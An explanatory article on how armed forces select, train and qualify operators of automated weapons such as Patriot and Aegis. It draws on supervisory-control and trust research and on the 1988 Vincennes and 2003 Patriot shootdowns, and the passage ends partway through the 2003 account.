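# Selecting, Qualifying and Training the Human Operators of Automated Military Systems

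## What operators of automated weapons do and how they are prepared

The operator of an automated military system runs or supervises a weapon or vehicle that does much of its work by itself. Operators sit at the consoles of air defence batteries, in the control rooms of warships and at ground stations for remotely piloted aircraft. Most of the time they watch a computer do a task, but occasionally they must stop it or take over. Armed forces prepare operators through selection (choosing, before training, the people most likely to do the job well), training, and qualification (formally deciding that a trained person or crew may do the job on actual duty).

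Much of the research on this work concerns Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Eighteen countries operate it, according to *Patriot*, a reference page from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A Patriot battery has a radar, several missile launchers and a truck-mounted control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a field manual, only the control station has people in it during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted assistant work at the two consoles, and another soldier runs the communications. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019), which reports on interviews with Patriot soldiers, describes the same crew structure three decades later. On deployment, operators typically served 12 to 24 hours at a stretch.

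### One engagement in two firing modes

When the radar detects an object flying towards an airfield that the battery protects, Patriot's computer tracks the object, labels it as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile, and ranks it among the other targets. The computer does this in both firing modes. The crew add outside information that the radar cannot supply and apply the rules of engagement, which set out when they may fire.

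In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In either mode, the operator can still abort the missile in flight, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). John Hawley was an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on Patriot went back to the late 1970s. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan, in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, call semi-automatic firing "management by consent" and automatic firing "management by exception", and say that operators have about 15 seconds to veto a launch in automatic mode.

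The result of doing nothing depends on the mode. A distracted crew lets an attacker through in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fails to catch the computer's mistakes. If the computer has mislabelled a friendly aircraft, the crew's inaction may kill the people in it.

Hawley thinks the jump from Patriot's semi-automatic mode to its automatic mode is much larger than it looks on the ten-step scale of automation by Thomas Sheridan, the MIT engineer who founded this field of study. The two modes correspond to neighbouring steps on that scale. At step five the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at step six it allows the operator a limited time to veto. Semi-automatic mode grew out of earlier air defence systems, whereas engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot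 works lower down, where tracks are more cluttered and ambiguous, and its automatic mode gives the crew few points at which to influence an engagement.

Crews cannot always stay in semi-automatic mode, though. Hawley accepts that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to take part in every step, and that a mass attack could overwhelm a crew that controlled the system too closely.

Requiring an operator's approval does not guarantee that the operator exercises judgement. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, because an operator with less time can end up approving the use of force without evaluating it. The proposal exempts time-critical defensive systems, where operators have the least time. Cummings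 and her co-authors considered even Patriot's 15 seconds too short to identify false targets and check by other means whether a target is friendly. Five seconds probably gives an operator time to react but little time to verify anything.

The Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns on warships work in a similar way. They are a last defence against incoming missiles, and they find and engage targets by themselves once a person has switched them on. Schraagen notes in *Bounded Autonomy* that operators set the limits of speed and approach angle that make something a target, and can override the gun while it runs. The guns still fit the US Defense Department's definition of an autonomous weapon because they can select and engage targets without further human input, even though an operator can intervene.

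### Supervisory control and the ironies of automation

Engineers call this work supervisory control. The operator sets goals for an automated system, watches it and steps in when needed, instead of controlling it directly. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces the idea to spaceflight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours to arrive, so Sheridan proposed dividing control between people on the ground and a computer on board.

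Sheridan also listed five functions that stay with the human supervisor, and they apply fairly easily to a missile crew. The crew plans the defence. It enters the settings that govern how the computer will treat each track, which Sheridan calls teaching the computer. It monitors the displays, intervenes when something looks wrong, and learns lessons from the episode for the next plan.

Operating an automated weapon is a different job from controlling one manually. Hawley and his co-authors explain why using a scheme from the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, which divides work into three kinds: skilled action performed smoothly without conscious thought, the application of stored rules, and reasoning in situations that no rule covers. Automation takes over most of the skilled action and applies many of the rules. The operator must still do the reasoning, but with much less routine contact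 with the system to draw on.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of the problem automation creates for operators. It concerns industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but its argument also applies to automated weapons. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. These usually amount to monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails, and people are in a poor position to do either well.

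Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Making operators keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing them. If designers installed a computer because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, the operator also cannot check its decisions in real time. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls an impossible task.

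Taking over is no easier. Manual skills decay without use, so an expert operator who has spent a long time monitoring may no longer be one. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. They also need to understand what the process is doing, and that takes time. Bainbridge notes that manual plant operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. She also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had gained by running them by hand, which their successors would never acquire. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

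Some of this needs care when applied to weapons. A Patriot crew also repairs faults, sends reports and handles orders, so the half-hour figure does not mean that it is useless for the rest of its watch. On speed, however, the military case is harder than Bainbridge's, because missile defence leaves a person responsible for making corrections in a matter of seconds. Bainbridge thought operators could intervene manually if the process could run for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. For failures within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built.

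Hawley and his colleagues thought expertise was a partial remedy. Research suggests that skilled performers can follow a situation with less constant involvement than novices and regain their understanding of it faster after an interruption. By 2017 Hawley was less hopeful, and wrote that he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for the supervisor of a nearly autonomous weapon.

### What operators understand, and how far they trust

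Three terms help explain why operators judge a situation well or badly. A mental model is the operator's picture of how the system works, used to predict what it will do. The engineer Mica Endsley defines situation awareness as perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. An operator with good situation awareness sees a track descending, understands that it is an airliner off its route, and foresees that the computer, now in automatic mode, will fire on it. The operator cannot foresee this without a sound mental model. Automation bias is accepting a system's output without checking it, even when contrary evidence is on the screen.

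Trust connects the operator's mental model to what the operator does. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They distinguish trust from reliance, which is behaviour. For example, an operator may trust an automatic aid but leave it off because switching it on takes too long.

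Calibrated trust matches what the system can do in the situation at hand. When the system is a weapon, trusting it too much or too little can kill people. Overtrust leads to misuse, where people rely on the system when they should not, and distrust leads to disuse, where they reject help that would have served them.

Lee and See add that trust can be right on average and still be wrong in particular situations. They use the word "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a system classifies 99 per cent of tracks correctly in one kind of situation and 60 per cent in another. An operator who trusts it at 80 per cent throughout trusts it too little in the first and too much in the second. Good trust also needs what they call "specificity", which means that it should attach to a particular function or mode rather than the whole machine, and change as conditions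 change.

Lee and See argue that such trust should rest on the automation's performance (what it does), process (how it does it) and purpose (why its designers built it), and conclude that trust based on only one of these tends to be volatile. In *Enabling Advanced Air Mobility Operations through Appropriate Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Chancey, Politowicz and Le Vie of NASA treat the three as parts of the operator's mental model. They hypothesize that the closer this model is to the designer's own, the better calibrated the operator's trust will be, but say this still needs to be tested in experiments.

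In a hypothetical case, a ship's gun selects targets by speed and approach angle alone, but one operator believes that it also checks for a friendly identification signal. For weeks no friendly aircraft flies at a speed and angle that would make the gun fire, so the gun makes no errors and the operator's trust grows. Then a friendly aircraft descends fast towards the ship. The operator expects the gun not to fire and does not intervene. A colleague who has seen the same record but knows how the gun selects targets overrides it at once. Experience could not have corrected the first operator's mistake, because the gun would have behaved the same way in those weeks if it did check for the signal. An operator can also trust the gun too little. One who thinks it fires at anything that moves will switch it off whenever a friendly boat passes, leaving the ship undefended.

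Patriot soldiers seem to consider incomplete understanding of the system a more serious problem than automation bias. Drzymala and colleagues asked 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by the harm they could do to a mission, with 8 as the worst. Incomplete understanding averaged 6.9 and automation bias 3.0. Most of the soldiers said that the Army's warnings about the consequences had stopped them from simply deferring to the machine when deciding whether to fire. These are opinions from a small group, and the technical specialists among them were more worried about automation bias than the rest. From the interviews, the researchers came to think that the bias often comes from missing knowledge. For example, an operator who does not know how a maintenance fault affects the radar has no reason to doubt what it shows.

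### What selection, training and qualification can each put right

Selection screens recruits for the aptitude and traits they already have. It matters more for automated systems than one might expect, because these systems often demand more aptitude from their operators, according to the industrial studies that Hawley and his co-authors review. But no selection test can give a recruit a mental model of a particular weapon, and choosing keen people does not remove the limits of human vigilance.

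Test reliability, one measure of a selection test's quality, is how consistently the test measures a person. It is different from a machine's reliability, which is how often the machine is right. One way to estimate test reliability is to give the same people the same test twice and correlate the scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept exactly the same relative position. A questionnaire on people's general readiness to trust others, which Lee and See discuss, reached 0.56 over seven months.

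Predictive validity is the correlation between a selection test score and later performance. At 0, the test is no better than choosing candidates at random, and at 1 it would rank them perfectly. Later performance is hard to measure for supervisors of automated weapons, because the intervention that matters most may never come up in their careers.

Training can build the mental model and maintain skills that would otherwise fade. Hawley and his colleagues divide its content into facts and rules, tactical decisions, and the console procedures for carrying them out. The tactical part supports adaptive decision-making, the ability to decide well when events do not fit practised drills. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Bainbridge therefore wanted training in general strategies, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then put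 them in the system to provide intelligence. Vigilance is also hard to train because, as Drzymala and her co-authors point out, it takes long periods of watching, which crews seldom do before they deploy.

Qualification can keep an unready crew from operating the system, but it does not make crews more skilled, and it tests only the situations that the examiners thought to include. It also shapes earlier training, because units teach what the examiners will check. Soldiers told Drzymala's team that learning to interpret the system under adverse conditions took a great deal of training beyond certification. Hawley argues that before 2003, the year Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, the Army put too much effort into certifying crews and too little into making them skilled.

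Selection, qualification and training cannot fix some faults. If a weapon's automatic mode gives its crew almost no opportunity to intervene, better operators with better training will not change that, and it is up to the designers or the commander who chooses the mode to fix the problem.

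## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and the testing of decisions under stress

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight across the Persian Gulf from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, an air defence system with a long-range radar and computers that can track many aircraft at once and guide missiles to them. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly from take-off and showed it climbing, but several of the crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them.

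The operators overlooked a correct reading from the computer, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. The shootdown led the Navy to set up a large research programme on how people make decisions under stress, which developed many of the methods described below.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, published as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). The evidence is unusually detailed because the ship's data tapes recorded the airliner's track second by second, along with the buttons that most of the console operators pressed. Investigators could therefore compare the system's data with the crew's recollections.

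### Seven minutes in the combat information centre

The US Navy was escorting tankers through the Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 the Iraqi air force had attacked a US frigate, the Stark, by mistake. Commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. Shortly before the shootdown, Iran moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian aircraft shared. There were also intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July weekend.

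Flight 655 took off at 9.47 a.m., 27 minutes late. By then Vincennes had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. In the combat information centre, the room from which Captain Will Rogers commanded the ship, an operator labelled its track "unknown, assumed enemy". Local instructions required that label for every aircraft coming from Iran.

A sailor checked the airline timetable and did not find the flight. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, attributes this partly to the darkness, a time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai, and the late departure. The identification supervisor also interrogated the aircraft's transponder, a device that answers a radio signal with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use Mode III codes, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The supervisor saw a Mode II code on a separate indicator beside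 the main display, and US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s.

The airliner never sent that code. The indicator picked up replies from a set distance, and the setting did not change as the aircraft moved. The supervisor left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so it could have received a reply from a military aircraft on the ground there. The tactical information coordinator interrogated the airliner again and got only a Mode III reply. By then the F-14 report had gone out over the internal voice circuits, and someone had labeled the track "F-14" on the large screens.

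At 9.51 Rogers told his headquarters that he intended to fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. An officer behind him called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge this. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings. Rogers held fire when it reached 20 miles, because the ship had detected none of the electronic emissions that would have confirmed it was a fighter.

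When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was losing height. At 9:54, 20 to 30 seconds later, Rogers turned the firing key. Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet.

Rogers had focused mostly on the gunboats during these minutes. One of the ship's two main guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. The turn threw books and loose equipment off the desks. Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes when he decided to fire.

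### What Aegis recorded and what the crew remembered

The U.S. Department of Defense report sets the recorded data beside the testimony. The largest differences concern the last two minutes.

| Point in the flight | Aegis data | Crew member's account |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder code | Mode III only, code 6760 | Mode II code 1100 and Mode III code 6675 (identification supervisor) |
| 20 miles from the ship | About 10,000 feet, climbing | Losing height (missile system supervisor) |
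| 15 miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet (an air controller) |
| Just before launch | 12,000 feet, climbing, 380 knots | 7,800 feet, descending, 445 knots (identification supervisor) |
| 10 miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet (a tracking operator) |

Operators in the same room who broadcast the radio warnings gave the aircraft's altitude correctly as 4,000 feet, then 7,000, then about 10,000, in agreement with Aegis. Anyone following the warnings could have worked out that the aircraft was climbing.

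Some of the false memories probably formed after the missiles hit. Fogarty concluded that one supervisor who remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet had seen the airliner as it fell, 33 seconds after impact. The ship's message to headquarters that evening also gave 7,800 feet and 445 knots, so crew members may have picked up the figures from one another. The testimony is therefore weak evidence of what each person believed at the moment of firing, but later memory errors do not explain the reports of descent that several people heard before the launch.

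The tapes also show operators failing at routine console work. The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator had to choose a weapon before the system would continue. He pressed the wrong button five times and received the same prompt each time, while a colleague pressed another button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar that the coordinator had not yet authorised. Rogers had certified the coordinator for the post, but the inquiry called the air defence team experienced and qualified except in the coordinator's position.

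The recordings do not cover the consoles of Rogers and the two officers beside him, so nobody can establish what information those three had called up. The large screens in front of them could not show altitude in real time. They had to compare successive numbers on a small console display to see whether the aircraft was climbing.

### The inquiry's explanation

After the hearings, a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist examined why the testimony and the data disagreed. Drawing on their work, Fogarty suggested that stress, fixation on one task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part. Once the tactical information coordinator was convinced the aircraft was an F-14, he appears to have made new information fit the attack he expected, which the report calls "scenario fulfillment".

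It also suggests, more simply, that the coordinator may have read out the range, which really was decreasing, and listeners took it for altitude, or that he may have mixed up the two numbers on his display. The inquiry did not settle which explanation was correct. The explanations are partly compatible, since a person who expects an attack is more likely to hear "decreasing" as a dive.

The way the team was organised made the error harder to catch. Rogers had moved air defence coordination to an experienced officer sitting beside him, and left the less experienced coordinator working largely as a console operator. But the experienced officer also had to send reports to headquarters by radio, which left him less able to assess the aircraft himself. He accepted the reports of descent without checking his own console. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted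 to people" he had found reliable.

That was a kind of trust in colleagues rather than in the machine. Lee and See's idea of specificity applies here too. The officer had good reason to trust these colleagues in general, but he could not know from that whether this report of descent was correct.

Senior commanders disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because a climbing aircraft could still have attacked and Rogers had almost no time left. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Both supported the finding that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had.

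### Was stress the right explanation?

Critics argue that the inquiry took the time pressure as given, when Rogers had created much of it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, published five years after the shootdown, describes Rogers sailing at high speed towards gunboats that did not threaten him. By its account, the ship entered Iranian waters at about 9.40, Rogers received permission to fire at 9.41, and the boats turned towards him only at 9.42. If he had approached more slowly, he would have had more time to work out what was happening.

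Cox confirms that the ship was in Iranian waters, against standing orders, and says that the admiral who gave permission to fire did not know this. The criticism therefore has a firm basis, although it does not explain why the crew misread the aircraft. Training people to cope with a crisis is only part of the remedy if their commander could have avoided it.

Much of the criticism comes from David Carlson, who commanded the frigate Sides, 18 miles away. *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports on an article in which he said that the cruiser was already nicknamed "Robo Cruiser". Carlson received much the same radar data as Rogers and judged the aircraft harmless because it was slow and climbing and showed no radar emissions. He did not challenge Rogers because he assumed that an Aegis cruiser had information he lacked.

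Carlson's ship was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading straight for it, so the comparison does not show whether a different captain would have held fire in the same situation as the Vincennes.

Another explanation concerns the numbers that computers assigned to aircraft. Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number Sides had given it. According to Cox, Rogers later asked about 4474, and his crew correctly told him that it was descending at 450 knots, but by then 4474 belonged to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman.

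The official timeline gives this some support. A Vincennes operator briefly selected the reused track 4474 at 9.52, when the jet was about 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Crew members remembered a similar speed, 445 knots, for the airliner, which was flying at about 380. However, the system dropped the track about 40 seconds later, apparently before the final reports of descent began.

The U.S. Naval Institute article objects that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the reused number appeared. This is a good reason to doubt that the number caused his first decision, but a weaker reason to doubt that the confusion affected his last one, because he had let the aircraft pass the 20-mile point and was still deciding.

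The explanations call for different remedies. Stress training may help a crew that interprets evidence to fit its expectations, but it will not stop a computer from reusing track numbers. Designers have to fix that problem, and the people who choose captains have to consider how ready a candidate is to seek a fight.

### The Navy's research programme

As part of the official response, Crist recommended a programme to test how stress affects people who run the command systems of modern warships, with measures of human performance built into battle simulations. Johnston and Paris, researchers at the Navy's training systems centre in Orlando, trace the start of the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress programme, or TADMUS, to the Vincennes and Stark incidents. The Office of Naval Research sponsored TADMUS through the 1990s.

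TADMUS researchers wanted to know what errors crews make under pressure, and how training and better displays could reduce them. They drew on the idea of recognition-primed decision making, which holds that experienced people often recognise a situation as a familiar type and respond accordingly, without comparing options. The speed of this method is valuable in air defence, but the crew of Vincennes misidentified the type of situation they faced.

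To compare training methods, researchers needed a repeatable task and a way to score it. Hseu, Volpe and colleagues (1992) presented such a task in *A Performance Assessment Task for Examining Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. Hutchins and Kowalski reported early work on performance measures and on the typical errors that a decision support system would have to prevent.

*Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, by Johnston, Paris and Smith, gives the most complete description of the later method. It describes the programme's final experiment in 1999. Six officers sat at networked personal computers that imitated the displays of a combat information centre. They served as captain, tactical action officer, air warfare coordinator, tactical information coordinator, identification supervisor and electronic warfare supervisor. Most of these posts had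 been central to the Vincennes case. The officers talked through headsets, and role players read scripted messages from other ships and aircraft.

Each test scenario lasted 30 minutes and was set in the Persian Gulf. The stress came from the workload, ambiguous evidence and lack of time. In one type of problem, the rules of engagement required the crew to wait until an approaching aircraft had left its own country's airspace before warning it. In narrow waters, the aircraft might already be close enough to fire by then, so following the normal sequence would use up the time the crew needed to decide.

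To measure how stressed the participants felt, the researchers also had them rate their workload and fatigue after each scenario on a standard questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index. An eye tracker recorded the tactical action officer's gaze 250 times a second, and the researchers used changes in pupil size to estimate mental effort. Gaze records can show whether an officer looked at the altitude, which the Vincennes tapes could not.

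### How observers score a decision

Trained observers gave each team event-based scores rather than only an overall mark. The scenario's writers placed events at known times and listed the actions that each should prompt, and the observers recorded whether and when the team took them. This method gives different teams the same opportunities to show a skill and lets an examiner find where a decision went wrong.

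Johnston and colleagues used two main measures. The Air Defense Warfare Team Performance Index covered the sequence from detecting an aircraft to deciding whether to engage it. It separated planning from execution for actions such as warnings, because a team may say it will act and then act late. The Air Defense Warfare Team Observation Measure covered four aspects of teamwork: information exchange, communication, supporting behaviour, and leadership and initiative.

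A hypothetical scenario shows how the scoring works. Twelve minutes into the exercise, an aircraft leaves a shared military and civilian airfield 40 miles away and flies towards the ship at six miles a minute. A minute later, a role player reports that it is a fighter, but the consoles show a civilian aircraft's code and a steady climb. The examiners give the team until minute 17, when the aircraft will be 10 miles away, to decide whether to fire.

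| Expected action | Deadline | Did the team plan it aloud? | When did the team do it? |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Ask the aircraft to identify itself | 13:00 | Yes | 12:40 |
| Repeat the transponder check | 14:00 | Yes | 15:10, late |
| Warn the aircraft | 15:20 | Yes | 14:50 |
| Assign a missile without firing | 15:20 | Yes | 15:00 |
| Tell the captain that it is climbing | 16:00 | No | Never |

With one point for each action, the team scores four out of five for planning and three out of five for execution. If the captain holds fire and the aircraft turns out to be an airliner, the outcome is right, but nobody gave the captain the most useful evidence, and the same team might fire next time. If an operator saw the climb and didn't report it, that would also count as a failure of information exchange on the teamwork measure.

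A fair test needs a matching scenario in which the aircraft is hostile. Otherwise a captain who never fires would get a perfect outcome score without having to tell hostile aircraft from harmless ones. The hostile version should begin in much the same way, so that the team cannot recognise it from the opening.

The observers can add error. If two observers give the same team very different marks, the team's score depends partly on who was watching, which makes the test less reliable. Johnston and colleagues call adequate agreement between observers a major challenge. To improve it, they redesigned the scoring form, brought the observers to a common view of each stage, and gave them a notebook of detailed criteria.

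### Training crews to change how they work

Several TADMUS experiments tested training that addressed problems seen on Vincennes. Daniel Serfaty, Elliot Entin and their colleagues trained teams to change how they coordinate as their workload rises. In a quiet period, an officer can ask colleagues for information and wait for replies. When everyone is busy, requests take time and crowd the voice circuit, so team members do better if they anticipate what the officer needs and send it unasked. To do this, they need a shared understanding of the situation and of each other's jobs.

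In stress exposure training, trainees first learn how stress affects thinking and behaviour, then practise ways of managing it, and finally carry out the task while instructors add pressures such as noise or a shorter time limit. The instructors increase the pressure gradually because a beginner who is overwhelmed at the start may learn little about the task.

Critical thinking training deals most directly with scenario fulfilment. Instructors teach officers to treat an identification as a story that must account for all the evidence. An officer who believes a fighter is attacking has to ask why it is climbing and sending a civilian code. Each fact may have an innocent or a hostile explanation, but the officer should reconsider a story that needs several special assumptions to fit the evidence. If there is no time to do so, the officer has to act on the best account available.

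Johnston and Paris report that, in experiments, training in stress exposure, critical thinking and team leadership produced improvements in individuals as well as teams. These results are evidence that training can change behaviour in a demanding simulation. According to Johnston and colleagues, most of the TADMUS training experiments used teams of three or five, so their final experiment also tested whether the methods worked with a more complete air defence team.

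The researchers planned to compare eight six-person teams that received training and a new decision support display with eight that received neither. All the participants were experienced naval officers who were attending a course for future department heads and had spent at least 48 hours on the simulator. Every team would face the same four test scenarios, in varying order. Four teams had completed the experiment when the researchers described it in 1999.

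Teaching every TADMUS method would have taken about twelve and a half hours, so the researchers chose a shorter programme. Officers spent two and a half hours on a computer course in decision making and half an hour learning to recognise good and poor teamwork. They then practised as a team for two and a half hours. An instructor led the review after the first practice scenario. The officer playing the captain led the review after the second, while the team identified its own mistakes.

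Only 11 of the 77 learning objectives the researchers found in earlier TADMUS work concerned managing stress. The researchers gave priority to the other two groups, decision making and teamwork. This was a practical choice, but it means the experiment mainly tested whether better skills hold up under pressure and was not a strong test of whether people can learn to control their reactions to stress.

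The experiment also could not isolate the effect of the training, because the trained teams had the new display and took part for two days instead of one. Five earlier teams had used the display without the training, but mainly to refine the procedure. With only eight teams in each group, a conventional statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about one and a half standard deviations, which would put the average trained team ahead of roughly 93 per cent of untrained ones. The experiment could easily miss a smaller benefit that would still matter in combat.

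Aegis crews have misidentified aircraft since TADMUS ended, most recently in 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy fighter. These errors do not show that the TADMUS methods failed, because a method can work in an experiment and still have little effect on a fleet that does not keep using it.

### Does conduct in a simulator predict conduct in combat?

The record of Vincennes before the shootdown gives reason for caution. In May 1988 three exercises tested the crew's understanding of the rules of engagement, and the ship had the top readiness rating for air defence. Fogarty judged the crew adequately trained. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Air Incident* reports that the sailors had trained with Aegis for a full year, including in simulated combat, but had never faced the pressure of actual combat.

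The U.S. Naval Institute article quotes a letter from an analyst who had helped to run wargames at a Navy tactical school that Rogers attended. The analyst remembered him as a difficult student who often broke the rules of engagement. A simulation might usefully reveal such behaviour before an officer takes command. But the analyst wrote the letter more than a year after the shootdown, and people remember warning signs more readily once they know the outcome. To know whether such behaviour predicts problems in command, one would also need the records of officers who played the same way and later commanded without incident.

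A simulator score is probably better evidence of how a crew handles workload than of how it handles fear. A computer can present ten ambiguous tracks and a short deadline, and sorting them out takes much the same mental work as on a ship. But it cannot easily make an officer believe that a wrong decision will kill his crew. The Vincennes team also had to contend with gunfire, flickering lights and a violently heeling ship.

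Surprise can be easier to reproduce in training than danger. In a study that the US Federal Law Enforcement Training Center (FLETC) began in 2000, trainees thought they were doing routine report writing until the scenario suddenly required a decision about deadly force. FLETC's *Stress and Decision Making* describes how researchers recorded their responses. A missile crew could face a similar change from a quiet watch to an ambiguous attack, but an exercise can't reproduce that change if everyone expects a battle from the start.

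Combat offers too few comparable cases to establish whether simulator scores predict how operators will perform in it. A more practical check is whether the scores predict conduct in a later, unannounced live exercise. The exercise would not reproduce the fear of death, but comparing the two would show whether the scores measure more than familiarity with the simulator.

### Adaptability as a trait and as a skill

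Crist thought the stress of commanding such ships called for people of "the highest personal suitability", which points towards selection. TADMUS concentrated mostly on training and displays for people the Navy had already chosen. Both approaches assume that some operators handle unexpected events better than others, but they differ on how much instruction can change this.

Part of the difficulty is that adaptability covers several kinds of behaviour. The psychologist Elaine Pulakos and her colleagues divided adaptive performance at work into eight dimensions:

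- handling emergencies
- handling work stress
- solving problems creatively
- dealing with uncertain situations
- learning new tasks and technologies
- adapting to other people
- adapting to other cultures
- adapting to physical conditions

The first four are closest to what an air defence crew must do in a sudden crisis. A person may be strong in one and weak in another; an operator may stay calm in an emergency but still cling to the first explanation that comes to mind. Calmness may depend a good deal on temperament, whereas the habit of checking an identification against the aircraft's altitude looks much easier to teach. A single score for adaptability would hide this difference from selectors and trainers.

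In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) argue that crews can develop adaptive expertise, but only once they have a solid command of routine operations. An operator who is still searching for the right button has little attention left for odd evidence, as the Vincennes coordinator's repeated mistakes suggest. Once crews know the routine, though, more of the same drills will not prepare them for events outside it. Army investigators made this criticism of Patriot training after 2003. Hawley and his colleagues endorse a recommendation by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, that crews train on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

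The surprises have to change, because if every exercise includes an airliner that looks like a fighter, crews will learn to expect one. Examiners can test the same skill in different scenarios, such as a transponder code that belongs to another aircraft, two tracks that exchange numbers, or a trusted colleague who gives a wrong altitude. A crew that does well in all three has probably learned to check evidence, and has not just memorised the Vincennes case.

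Testing the same people before and after training would help separate stable traits from learned skill. If nearly everyone improves but the best at the start remain the best, training works and selection is also worthwhile. If the ranking changes completely, an early test is a poor basis for rejecting anyone. The final TADMUS experiment tested teams only after training, so it could show whether trained teams did better but not which officers had been adaptable to begin with.

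## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the crews' trust in the system

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications from their computers and shot down a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The crew of the Vincennes had made the opposite mistake when they overlooked a correct reading from their computer.

US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements in that war, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against these aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005) found that Patriot batteries had engaged every missile that threatened a defended area, with eight clear successes and one probable one. Patriot could evidently hit missiles, but the decision about which tracks were missiles went wrong in the two engagements against aircraft.

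### The Tornado

The Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry, the pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Patriot crew's display showed it coming straight at them. They interrogated its identification transponder, got no reply and fired in self-defence. The missile hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

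The computer had compared the Tornado's flight path with a very broad profile based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world. The RAF inquiry thought the profile should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. The computer also used the lack of a transponder reply as a sign that a track was hostile. The crew's own check for a reply therefore added almost nothing, because the computer had already taken its absence into account.

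The transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. A reply in its encrypted code, Mode 4, would have prevented the engagement. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. As a result, the crew could not see the wider air picture and could reach their headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

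Accounts differ on how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its users, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The difference matters because the RAF inquiry found that if the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If they had a minute, they could perhaps have waited a little. But a real anti-radiation missile would have hit their radar, and the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

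### The F/A-18

The next near miss came on 24 March, when a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a radar-seeking missile that disabled the battery but injured no one. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the crew had left the system running automatically while they took cover.

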